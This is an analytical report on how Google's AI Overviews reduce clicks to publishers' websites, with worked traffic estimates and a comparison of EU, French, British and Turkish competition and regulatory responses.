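The measured loss of clicks depends on which results are counted. In SISTRIX's data, the first result lost 59% of its clicks, while all results together lost 42% in the same searches. In the July statement by CPA, GESTE and SPIIL, Noella Boullay of the CPA applied a figure for top results too broadly. She cited Ahrefs' 58% as the loss of clicks to publishers' sites, but Ahrefs measured only top-ranking pages.

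For all ordinary results, Pew's figures imply a loss of 47%, SISTRIX's 42% and the experiment's 38% to 40%. The methods have different weaknesses, and the experiment, which has the best design, gives the lowest estimate. A loss of about 40% on searches that show an overview is therefore well supported, at least for websites in general.

The share of all searches that end without a click is a poorer guide, because people have long used Google to check things like the weather or a spelling. An analysis by the research firm SparkToro, cited by UCLA Anderson Review, put the share as high as 68% in the United States in early 2026. But half of the searches in the experiment ended without a click to an outside site even when overviews were hidden.

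### From one search to a whole site

The share of its visits that a site loses to overviews is the product of three numbers: the share that come from Google Search, the share of those that come from searches now showing an overview, and the share of clicks lost on those searches.

Suppose a news site gets 100,000 visits a month, half of them from Google Search. Of those 50,000 visits, 40%, or 20,000, come from searches that now show an AI Overview. If the site loses 40% of those 20,000 visits, it loses 8,000. A journalist could correctly report that AI Overviews cut the site's clicks from affected searches by 40%, its Google search traffic by 16% or its total traffic by 8%.

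The result varies a great deal with the type of site, as these invented cases show:

| Site | Visits from Google Search | Share of these from searches with an overview | Clicks lost on those searches | Loss for the whole site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General news site | 50% | 40% | 40% | 8% |
| Newspaper that gets most of its readers from Discover | 15% | 13.5% | 40% | 0.8% |
| Health advice site | 80% | 70% | 50% | 28% |

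The same calculation can be used to check the Arcom range. With a 40% loss per affected search, a site could lose 33% of its total traffic only if more than 80% of all its visits came from searches with an overview, which is unlikely for any general newspaper. Even if the 33% refers only to search traffic, searches with overviews would have to supply more than 80% of the site's search visits. With Ahrefs' figure of a 58% loss per affected search, that share falls to 57%, which is still far above what anyone has found for news.

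The calculation excludes visits through links inside AI Mode, readers who stop using Google altogether, and people who never become regular readers of a newspaper because they did not click the first time. Losses of the last kind would build up over years and would not appear in a two-week experiment.

Measurements of real sites show a similar gap between search traffic and total audience. According to mind Media, the analytics firm Piano, whose clients include many French media companies, found that visits from search fell by 36% in 2025 while the total audience fell by 9%. Chartbeat found that total page views fell by only 6% between 2024 and 2025, and considered this a normal fluctuation after a year full of elections. Both firms saw readers arriving by other routes, such as newsletters, apps and direct visits.

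Among sites in Chartbeat's data, small publishers with fewer than 10,000 page views a day lost 60% of their Google Search traffic over the two years to March 2026, while large ones with more than 100,000 lost 22%. AI Overviews may not be the main reason for this difference, because Google also changes how it ranks results, and large publishers have better-known names that people search for directly.

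### What Google says about clicks

Google's Elizabeth Reid has written that outside studies "inaccurately suggest dramatic declines in aggregate traffic", according to the trade magazine Digiday. Google says the total number of clicks it sends to websites is "relatively stable" and the remaining clicks are of higher quality. Press Gazette reports that Google has been widely criticized for making these claims without publishing figures.

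The claim about total clicks and the experiment's result could both be true. Google counts clicks to every website, so the total could stay stable while newspapers lose readers and forums and video sites gain them. The number of searches may also have grown for other reasons. Digital Content Next, an American publishers' association, asked 19 of its members about their traffic from Google Search, and most reported a decline, according to Digiday.

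The evidence on the quality of the lost clicks is mixed. If summaries mainly absorbed shallow visits, the clicks that returned when Agarwal and Sen hid the overviews should have shown less engagement than existing traffic. PPC Land reports that the revised paper found no measurable difference. This is the most direct test of Google's claim so far.

Piano's data are more favorable to Google. Visitors from search fell by 36%, but revenue fell by only 16% because the average remaining visitor brought in 31% more from new subscriptions. This could be because most of the lost visitors would never have paid. Publishers may also have raised prices or improved their subscription offers that year, and Piano did not separate the effect of AI Overviews from other causes.

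Google could settle much of the dispute over how much traffic publishers lose to AI overviews. It records which searches showed an overview and what people clicked, and it could hide overviews from a random sample of users on a larger scale than any university could. Because its Search Console report on the AI features omits clicks, publishers have to rely on outside estimates. Some of these probably overstate publishers' losses, but Google is in a weak position to criticize them when its own data could replace them.

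### News searches

The most detailed public figures for a French-language newspaper come from Le Temps, a Swiss daily that has dealt with AI Overviews since March 2025. Its staff took their best-performing search queries, used an outside tool to check which ones triggered an overview, and compared click-through rates before and after overviews arrived. Bérengère Farcot, the paper's head of marketing and audience, gave the results to mind Media.

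On news queries with an overview, the click-through rate fell by 40%, from 7.2% to 4.3%. This is close to the American experiment's result, though it comes from a simple before-and-after comparison at one newspaper. Only about 13.5% of the paper's news queries triggered an overview, and this share had not grown in a year. For practical information and other articles that stay relevant, the share rose from 14% to 17%. Searches for the newspaper's own name almost never triggered an overview.

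If those news queries bring in an average number of clicks, a 40% loss on 13.5% of them would cut Le Temps's clicks from news searches by about 5%. Google supplies nearly 70% of the paper's traffic, but most of that comes from Discover, so the whole site would lose under 2% of its traffic. Farcot reports that traffic is stable at around 15 million page views a month, partly because Discover has grown, and that he sees no effect on advertising revenue.

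Le Temps' stable total traffic offers French publishers limited reassurance, because nearly half of its audience is in France, where readers did not have the summaries for most of this period.

Discover also limits the immediate damage for French newspapers. Virginie Clève, a consultant who works with several French media companies, told mind Media that Discover supplies 75% to 90% of the traffic that editorial sites get from Google, and often 85% to 90% for regional dailies. Dreyfus's estimate that search engines bring major news sites about half of their visits probably includes Discover. By Clève's figures, a regional daily gets few of its readers from the results pages where AI Overviews appear. Regional dailies would be much more exposed if Google added summaries to Discover in France, as it has in the United States. Farcot considers this the next big risk.

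News sites can also gain visits from links inside the summaries, but the press seems to get few of these links. BDM's *AI Overviews* (2026) reports on The Black Room's test of 25,000 Google queries in France. Google cited Wikipedia more often than all French press titles combined, and celebrity and women's magazines received most of the press citations. The Alliance's general-news titles therefore have a small share of the few links the press gets.

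### French traffic since the launch

*AI Overviews* (Fernandez, 2026) summarises an early French study that Ahrefs published on 16 September 2026. The study covered 963 websites of all kinds and compared the 28 days before the launch with the nine days after it. The median click-through rate fell by 5.7% overall and by 23.1% on sites where more than 20% of queries triggered an overview. The most exposed sites lost the most, as one would expect if the overviews were responsible.

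Median clicks fell by 8.8%, and by 12.3% for sites with a .fr address. These figures are less reliable because the nine days were at the end of July, when many French people go on holiday and search for different things. A comparison with the same weeks of 2025 would have partly corrected for this.

Pubstack, an advertising technology company, measured publishers' advertising instead of their traffic. It counted the auctions in which advertisers bid for space on the pages of 62 fairly stable French sites. On news sites, the number of auctions was 10.8% lower in July 2026 than a year earlier, and 15.6% lower in August. On entertainment sites, the decline shrank from July to August. Across all 62 sites, revenue per thousand auctions was already down 16.4% in July and hardly changed in August. Pubstack does not attribute any of this to AI Overviews, and the number of auctions can also fall when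 a publisher puts fewer advertisements on a page.

If the summaries did cause the extra 4.8-point drop on news sites, it would fit the single-digit losses in the worked example. Pubstack also cites a report in The Media Leader, a trade publication, that traffic had fallen 17% one month after the launch. That figure would be hard to reconcile with the others unless it covers only search traffic or includes the summer decline.

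About seven weeks after the launch, Dreyfus said that Le Monde's audience had not dropped suddenly, according to Search Engine Journal. The newspaper's English edition, most of whose readers already had AI Overviews, gained 7% in the first half of 2026. Le Monde is better protected than most publishers because its apps supplied 36% of its traffic in August and it earns money from subscriptions. Based on conversations with other publishers, Dreyfus also said that service content on subjects like health, food and cars may have lost up to half its audience in some cases.

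Florent Rimbert, who oversees digital development at the Alliance, said that early reports from publishers showed no massive impact. He had no combined figures yet and warned that Google's August anti-spam update made some sites' results harder to interpret. He added that overviews appeared mostly for questions whose answers do not go out of date, and that Google was still cautious about summarising breaking news. Jean-Paul Dietsch, who heads ACPM, the body that certifies French press audiences, also saw no collapse in August but thought the month too unusual to draw conclusions from.

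In the longest comparison so far, *Quel impact des IA Google sur le trafic des sites d'information ?*, the media researcher Nikos Smyrnaios (2026) used Similarweb estimates to track traffic to seven French and six British general-news sites. British readers already had AI Overviews, so if the French launch had a sudden effect, traffic to the French sites should have fallen relative to the British ones. He found no such relative drop, but a severe decline in both countries.

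Annual comparisons can mislead because of that general decline. Fernandez reports that French general-news sites had about 22% fewer visits in September 2026 than a year earlier, but notes that Google is not responsible for all of the fall. Part of it happened before 22 July, and British sites were losing readers too.

Smyrnaios's result is consistent with a small effect, since a loss of a few per cent would be hard to detect in estimated total traffic for thirteen sites, especially in a year when traffic to all of them was falling. But the result is evidence against the claim that French newspapers lost a third of their traffic when Google launched the features. To prove serious harm from lost readers, the Alliance will need its members' own records of clicks from Google Search, separated into searches with and without an overview.

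## The European Commission and British cases on the same features

The European Commission opened an investigation into AI Overviews and AI Mode in December 2025, eight months before the Alliance complained. The investigation covers some of the same conduct as the complaint, and EU law may stop the Autorité from running a parallel case. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has imposed rules on Google, and those rules led to the opt-out that Google now offers in France.

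### The first complaint to Brussels

The Independent Publishers Alliance, a nonprofit that does not name its members, complained to the Commission on 30 June 2025. The Movement for an Open Web, which represents digital advertisers and publishers, and Foxglove, a British campaign group on technology, also signed the complaint. According to Reuters' *Google's AI Overviews hit by EU antitrust complaint from independent publishers*, they accused Google of using publishers' material to write summaries and placing these above the publishers' own links. They also objected that publishers could not stop Google from using their material in the summaries, or to train its models, without disappearing from ordinary search results.

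The three groups asked for an interim measure to prevent irreparable harm, but the Commission has not announced one. It has a harder test to meet than the Autorité, which can act if it finds serious and immediate harm to the complainant, even without harm to competition. Under Regulation 1/2003, which governs how authorities enforce EU competition law, the Commission must find a risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition. A newspaper that is losing readers would have to show that its losses also weaken competition in some market.

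Google replied that it sends billions of clicks to websites each day, and that sites gain and lose traffic for many reasons, such as the season and routine changes to its ranking.

### What the Commission is investigating

The Commission opened formal proceedings on 9 December 2025, as case AT.40983. In the European Commission's *Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google*, it set out two concerns:

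- Google may have used web publishers' content for AI Overviews and AI Mode without appropriate compensation, and without letting publishers refuse unless they gave up their access to Google Search.
- Google may have used videos and other content on YouTube to train its AI models without paying the creators or letting them refuse, while its YouTube rules barred rival developers from training on the same content.

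The Commission is considering two kinds of abuse. The first is exploitation, in which a dominant firm imposes, for instance, unfair terms on those who depend on it. Article 102 expressly mentions unfair purchase prices, and a price of zero could be one. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* compares the Commission's case with Brazilian law, where the case law on exploitative abuse is less settled than in the EU, according to a lawyer in Rio de Janeiro. Even so, the Commission would need a way to tell a fair price from an unfair one. It could also argue that the terms are unfair because publishers had no real chance to negotiate, the approach the Autorité took to Google's free licence in 2020.

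In the second kind of abuse, a dominant firm keeps its rivals from competing. A rival AI company might pay newspapers €20 million a year for the articles behind its answers. If Google gets the same articles for free because no newspaper can do without Search, it can offer a similar service more cheaply. This part of the case does not depend on whether Google treats publishers fairly, and the Alliance's complaint makes no such claim. It may also help publishers less, since the Commission could give rivals better access to content without making anyone pay for it.

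The Commission does not say which law entitles publishers to "appropriate compensation". Newspapers throughout the EU have the press publishers' right, but the Commission's case also covers other websites, such as recipe sites, which have only ordinary copyright. For those sites, it would have to rely more heavily on Google's market power.

### The European Publishers Council's complaint

In February 2026 the European Publishers Council, a lobby group for large media companies, filed its own complaint under Article 102, which it presented as a complement to the investigation. The council's chairman, Christian Van Thillo, said it was not resisting AI but trying to stop a dominant firm from taking content without consent or fair payment.

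The council also relies on copyright, arguing that Google systematically breaches the press publishers' right and that such breaches help to show an abuse. Advocate General Szpunar's November opinion in the Hungarian case makes this harder to argue for summaries that contain only facts, because in his view they do not infringe the right.

*The AI Complaint*, the European Publishers Council's summary of its case, says that AI Overviews appear for more than 40% of informational searches and that fewer than 5% of queries in interfaces like AI Mode lead to a click. The second figure looks low beside the American experiment, in which people in the AI Mode group clicked 0.36 times per conversation. Both figures could be right only if people asked many questions in each conversation or opened several links at once.

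The council wants the Commission to give publishers control over the use of their content in AI, data on how Google uses that content and how this affects their traffic, and a framework for licences and payment. It warns that money cannot repair all the damage, because a publisher that loses contact with its readers also loses data about them and chances to sell subscriptions.

Google called the claims inaccurate and said it provided "easy-to-use controls", according to the Irish Examiner's *EU publishers file antitrust complaint against Google's AI services*. That answer was weak in February, because Google did not announce a separate opt-out until June.

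### The questionnaire on the opt-out

In July 2026 the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire about the new opt-out, with replies due by 28 August. It asked whether they would use the opt-out and what would influence their decision, according to Reuters' *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026). It also asked about the search box changes Google announced in May, which combine AI Overviews and AI Mode in one AI search.

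The questionnaire belongs to the antitrust investigation under Article 102. It is separate from the Commission's enforcement against Google, at the same time, of the Digital Markets Act, the EU law that sets fixed rules for the largest platforms. On 23 July, the Commission found in *Case DMA.100193* (European Commission, 2026) that Google ranked its own services, such as flight and hotel search, more favourably than others, and fined it €460 million. The finding did not cover AI Overviews (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*).

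Publishers' answers may be hard to interpret. If few plan to opt out, they may be content with the AI features, or they may dislike them but fear losing the links. Stanciuc (2026), in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*, describes the choice as between two unattractive options. The question about what influences publishers is therefore more useful than the one about whether they will opt out. The merged search box also matters, because a publisher that opts out loses more if AI answers fill more of the page.

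An opt-out can address only part of the Commission's first concern. It lets publishers refuse, without providing payment for those who stay in. It also does not cover the period before June 2026, when AI Overviews ran for more than a year in countries such as Germany and Italy. The Commission can still fine a firm for an abuse that has ended.

If the Commission thought the opt-out was enough, it could make Google's offer binding and close the case without finding an infringement, much as the Autorité did with Google's promises in 2022. It would first have to publish a summary of the offer and give outsiders at least a month to comment. The July questionnaire came before any such step. By early December 2026, the Commission had announced no decision on the opt-out and published no summary of the replies.

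### The French coalition

The five French bodies that complained to the Commission in October wanted to add to the same investigation. They are the CPA, FNPS, GESTE, SEPM and SPIIL, which represent marketing businesses, online publishers, magazines and the specialised press. Their statement is dated 29 October, and GESTE posted it the next day.

The French website publishers' associations say they are the largest such group ever to take part in a case before the EU's competition authority, Rijo reports. They allege that publishers depend on Google to reach their audiences, while Google uses their content for features likely to replace visits to their sites. They say Google is not transparent enough about this use and publishers cannot effectively control it. They also accuse Google of using their content on unfair terms and favouring its own services, according to Position Zéro, a French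 site about search engines.

These allegations fit the Commission's investigation closely, though the statement cites no article of the EU treaties. The claim about unfair terms matches the first kind of abuse. The claim that Google favours its own services goes somewhat further than the Commission's announcement, which mentions that AI Overviews appear above the ordinary results but does not list this placement among its concerns.

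The coalition says it went to Brussels to give the Commission evidence from France. Three of its members had already linked their work to the Commission's case in July, when GESTE published their joint statement on the launch. The coalition probably had other reasons too. The Commission had already opened its case, so it did not need persuading to start one. Marketing businesses and many other websites also cannot use the neighbouring right or the 2022 commitments, whereas Article 102 protects any business that a dominant firm exploits. The magazine publishers could have used the French commitments as well, and joining the Brussels complaint does not prevent them from doing so.

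The coalition's members may also have stronger evidence of lost traffic than the Alliance's. Early figures show no sudden collapse at French general-news sites, but Louis Dreyfus of Le Monde has said articles on subjects like health, food and cars may have suffered far more. Magazines and specialist titles publish many of these articles. Position Zéro reports that the coalition describes losses of traffic and subscriptions since July, but the public statement contains no figures to check this against.

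### What the Commission's case leaves the Autorité

Under Article 11(6) of Regulation 1/2003, once the Commission opens proceedings, national authorities, including the Autorité, lose the power to apply EU competition rules to the practices concerned. The rule prevents two authorities from judging the same conduct differently.

The Autorité could not easily avoid the rule by using French law alone. Another article of the regulation requires a national authority to apply Article 102 alongside its own law on abuse when the abuse may affect trade between EU countries. Google's terms for publishers across Europe almost certainly meet that condition.

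The rule does not cover everything Google does. In *Slovak Telekom* (2021), the EU Court of Justice held that a national authority loses its power to act only if its case and the Commission's concern the same firm, alleged infringement, product and geographic markets, and period.

#### A new abuse case

A French abuse case about AI Overviews would concern the same firm as the Commission's case and largely the same alleged infringement, but whether it would concern the same period and country is more debatable. Google had not launched AI Overviews in France when the Commission opened its proceedings, so the Autorité could argue that the French conduct began later and in a different national market. Google could answer that it had merely extended to France a practice the Commission was already investigating. The Commission made no exception for France when it announced the case, and French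 publishers have since sent it evidence about their own country. Google's argument therefore seems stronger.

This makes the Alliance's success against Meta harder to repeat. Article 11(6) did not block that case, because the Commission's investigation concerns Google. The Autorité based its interim measures against Meta on a suspected breach of Article 102 and French abuse law. If it can no longer apply those rules to AI Overviews, it cannot order interim measures under them, however serious the harm.

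#### Enforcing the commitments

The Alliance asked the Autorité to enforce Google's 2022 commitments, which probably avoids most of the overlap with the Commission's case. The Autorité made those commitments binding more than three years before the Commission opened its case, and the Commission is not investigating whether Google keeps them. PPC Land also considers enforcement faster than a new abuse case.

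If the Autorité interpreted the commitments as requiring Google to pay for AI summaries, Google could still object that the Autorité was in effect deciding the Commission's case. The Autorité interprets commitments in light of the competition concerns behind them, and it accepted these under the same rules on abuse that the Commission is now applying. The Bard decision does not help with this objection, because the Autorité adopted it before the Commission opened proceedings.

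The risk therefore depends on what the Autorité decides. These possible findings run from the safest to the most exposed:

1. Google did not give a publisher data on clicks in Search that it had promised to provide.
2. Google made payment for older uses depend on a publisher's acceptance of new AI terms.
3. Google had to negotiate a separate payment for AI answers.
4. Google's terms for AI answers are unfair.

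The first two concern how Google negotiated, which the Commission's announcement does not mention. The fourth is almost exactly what the Commission is investigating, and the third partly overlaps with that investigation. The Alliance wants the third most, so Google would have good reason to contest the Autorité's power to make it.

Even if the Autorité had the power to act, a court could delay the result. The European Commission also pointed out that national courts must avoid rulings that would conflict with a decision it is considering. If Google appealed to the Paris court of appeal, the judges might wait for the Commission's decision, which has no deadline, before ruling on a point that both cases share.

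Renewing the commitments in 2027 could raise the same difficulty. The Autorité would have to adopt a new reasoned decision, possibly while the Commission's case was still open. It could renew the commitments for headlines, extracts and photographs in ordinary results without much overlap with that case. If it added an explicit duty to negotiate over AI answers, Google would have a stronger objection than it has to enforcement of the current text.

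Article 11(6) restricts only competition authorities applying competition law. It does not stop a publisher from suing Google in a civil court for infringing the neighbouring right. It also should not stop Arcom from setting a payment under the November 2026 law, because Arcom would be applying that right.

### The British requirement

The CMA could act sooner because it did not have to prove an abuse. It used the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which lets it give a firm "strategic market status" if the firm has substantial and entrenched market power in a digital activity and a position of strategic significance. It can then impose rules, called conduct requirements, on that activity. SCL's *CMA imposes new conduct requirement on Google Search under the DMCC Act* (2026) explains that these must be proportionate and serve fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency.

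The CMA designated Google in October 2025 for general search and search advertising, and began consulting on draft rules on 28 January 2026 (CMA, 2026). It imposed the publisher requirement on 3 June. This was the first conduct requirement under the new Act, according to the law firm Steptoe's overview, *The tiger awakes* (2026).

#### What Google must offer

The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) requires Google to give publishers effective controls over the use of their search content in generative AI, and to explain in clear language how it uses that content. The British Copyright Council's *Tender steps in the right direction* (2026), a summary by a body that represents rights holders, gives more detail:

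- News publishers must be able to keep their content out of AI Overviews.
- They must be able to stop Google from using it to train or fine-tune its models.
- When Google uses their content in an AI answer, it must credit them clearly and show a link that is easy to spot.
- Google must give them data on how users engage with their content in AI features.

The CMA's formal notice, *Publisher CR Notice*, also requires Google to present the options so that publishers can make informed decisions in their own interests. French publishers still have no click data from the AI features to base such decisions on. If the British duty on engagement data covers clicks, British publishers will be able to work out what staying in the AI features is worth to them, and the Autorité would find it harder to accept that Google cannot provide the same figures in France.

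The CMA followed this on 17 June with its *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), under which Google must rank ordinary results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including within its AI features. British publishers who fear that Google will demote them for opting out can therefore rely on a binding rule. The fifth of the 2022 commitments protects French publishers' ranking only against effects of the negotiations.

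#### The deadlines

Google told the CMA that it would need nine months to offer controls for individual pages within Search, according to PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt out rights today* (2026). The CMA accepted this and let Google build the controls in stages, with page-level controls due on 3 March 2027.

With page-level controls, a newspaper could keep a football match report in the AI answers, where a link might bring in a few readers, while withdrawing an exclusive from the same section. It might put the exclusive back a day later, once other sites had reported the findings.

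In March 2026, before the CMA's final decision, Google announced that it was developing a specific opt-out for AI features in Search. The CMA took this as a sign that complying would probably not be very burdensome. The announcement also suggests that the CMA's proposals had some effect before they became binding. *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google has since said it will offer the controls worldwide. French publishers may therefore benefit from the British rule, although it binds Google only in Britain.

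#### Payment

The requirement does not oblige Google to pay publishers or negotiate a price with them. The CMA expects that being able to refuse will put publishers "in a stronger position to negotiate content deals", as it said when it imposed the requirement.

This is plausible for a publisher whose articles Google cannot easily replace, such as a financial newspaper with its own data. It is less convincing for most daily news, because Google can take that from another paper and the requirement lets each publisher choose only for itself.

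The CMA told Parliament that it will monitor payments and is ready to propose further measures, "including work on payment for content if needed", if the publisher requirement does not secure a fair exchange of value. The 2024 Act also provides a last resort, the final offer mechanism, in which each side names a price and the CMA chooses one. The CMA can use it only after a firm has breached a CMA order by failing to agree fair payment terms. The publisher requirement contains no duty on payment terms, so the CMA would first have to impose one.

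Turkey's competition authority has gone a little further than the CMA in one respect. Its interim order of 8 October 2026 required Google to let news sites leave AI Overviews and AI Mode while staying in Search, according to *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026). The order also entitles publishers to non-discriminatory terms that reflect the value of their content. An authority can therefore cover both opt-outs and payment terms in one order before it finishes its investigation.

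### The routes compared

French publishers have three domestic routes, and only the Arcom route lets a public authority set the price itself. The French timelines below come from the Bard and Meta decisions. A contested case about AI answers could take longer, especially since Google settled the Bard case.

| Route | Legal test | Remedy available | Speed | Can the authority order payment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
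| France: enforcing the 2022 commitments | Did Google do what it promised? | Fine, and possibly an order to comply | About eight months for Bard, after a settlement | It can require negotiations and an offer, but does not set the price |
| France: a new abuse case | Is Google dominant, and did it abuse that position? A lower standard of proof applies to interim measures | Interim orders, then a fine and final orders, if Article 11(6) allows the case | Under ten months for the interim orders against Meta | It can order negotiations, but refused to set even a provisional price for Meta |
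| France: Arcom under the November 2026 law | Does the service use content covered by the neighbouring right? | Orders to hand over data, with fines, and a decision on payment | Untested | Yes, if talks fail |
| EU: the Commission's case | Did Google abuse a dominant position under Article 102? | Fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, orders to end the abuse, or binding commitments | Open for almost a year, with no deadline | It could require fair terms, but has not said whether it would address the price |
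| Britain: the conduct requirement | Does Google have strategic market status, and is the rule proportionate? | Binding rules on opting out, credit and data, with fines for breaches | About eight months from designation to the requirement, and nine more for page-level controls | Not under the present requirement. The CMA would have to add a duty on payment terms first |
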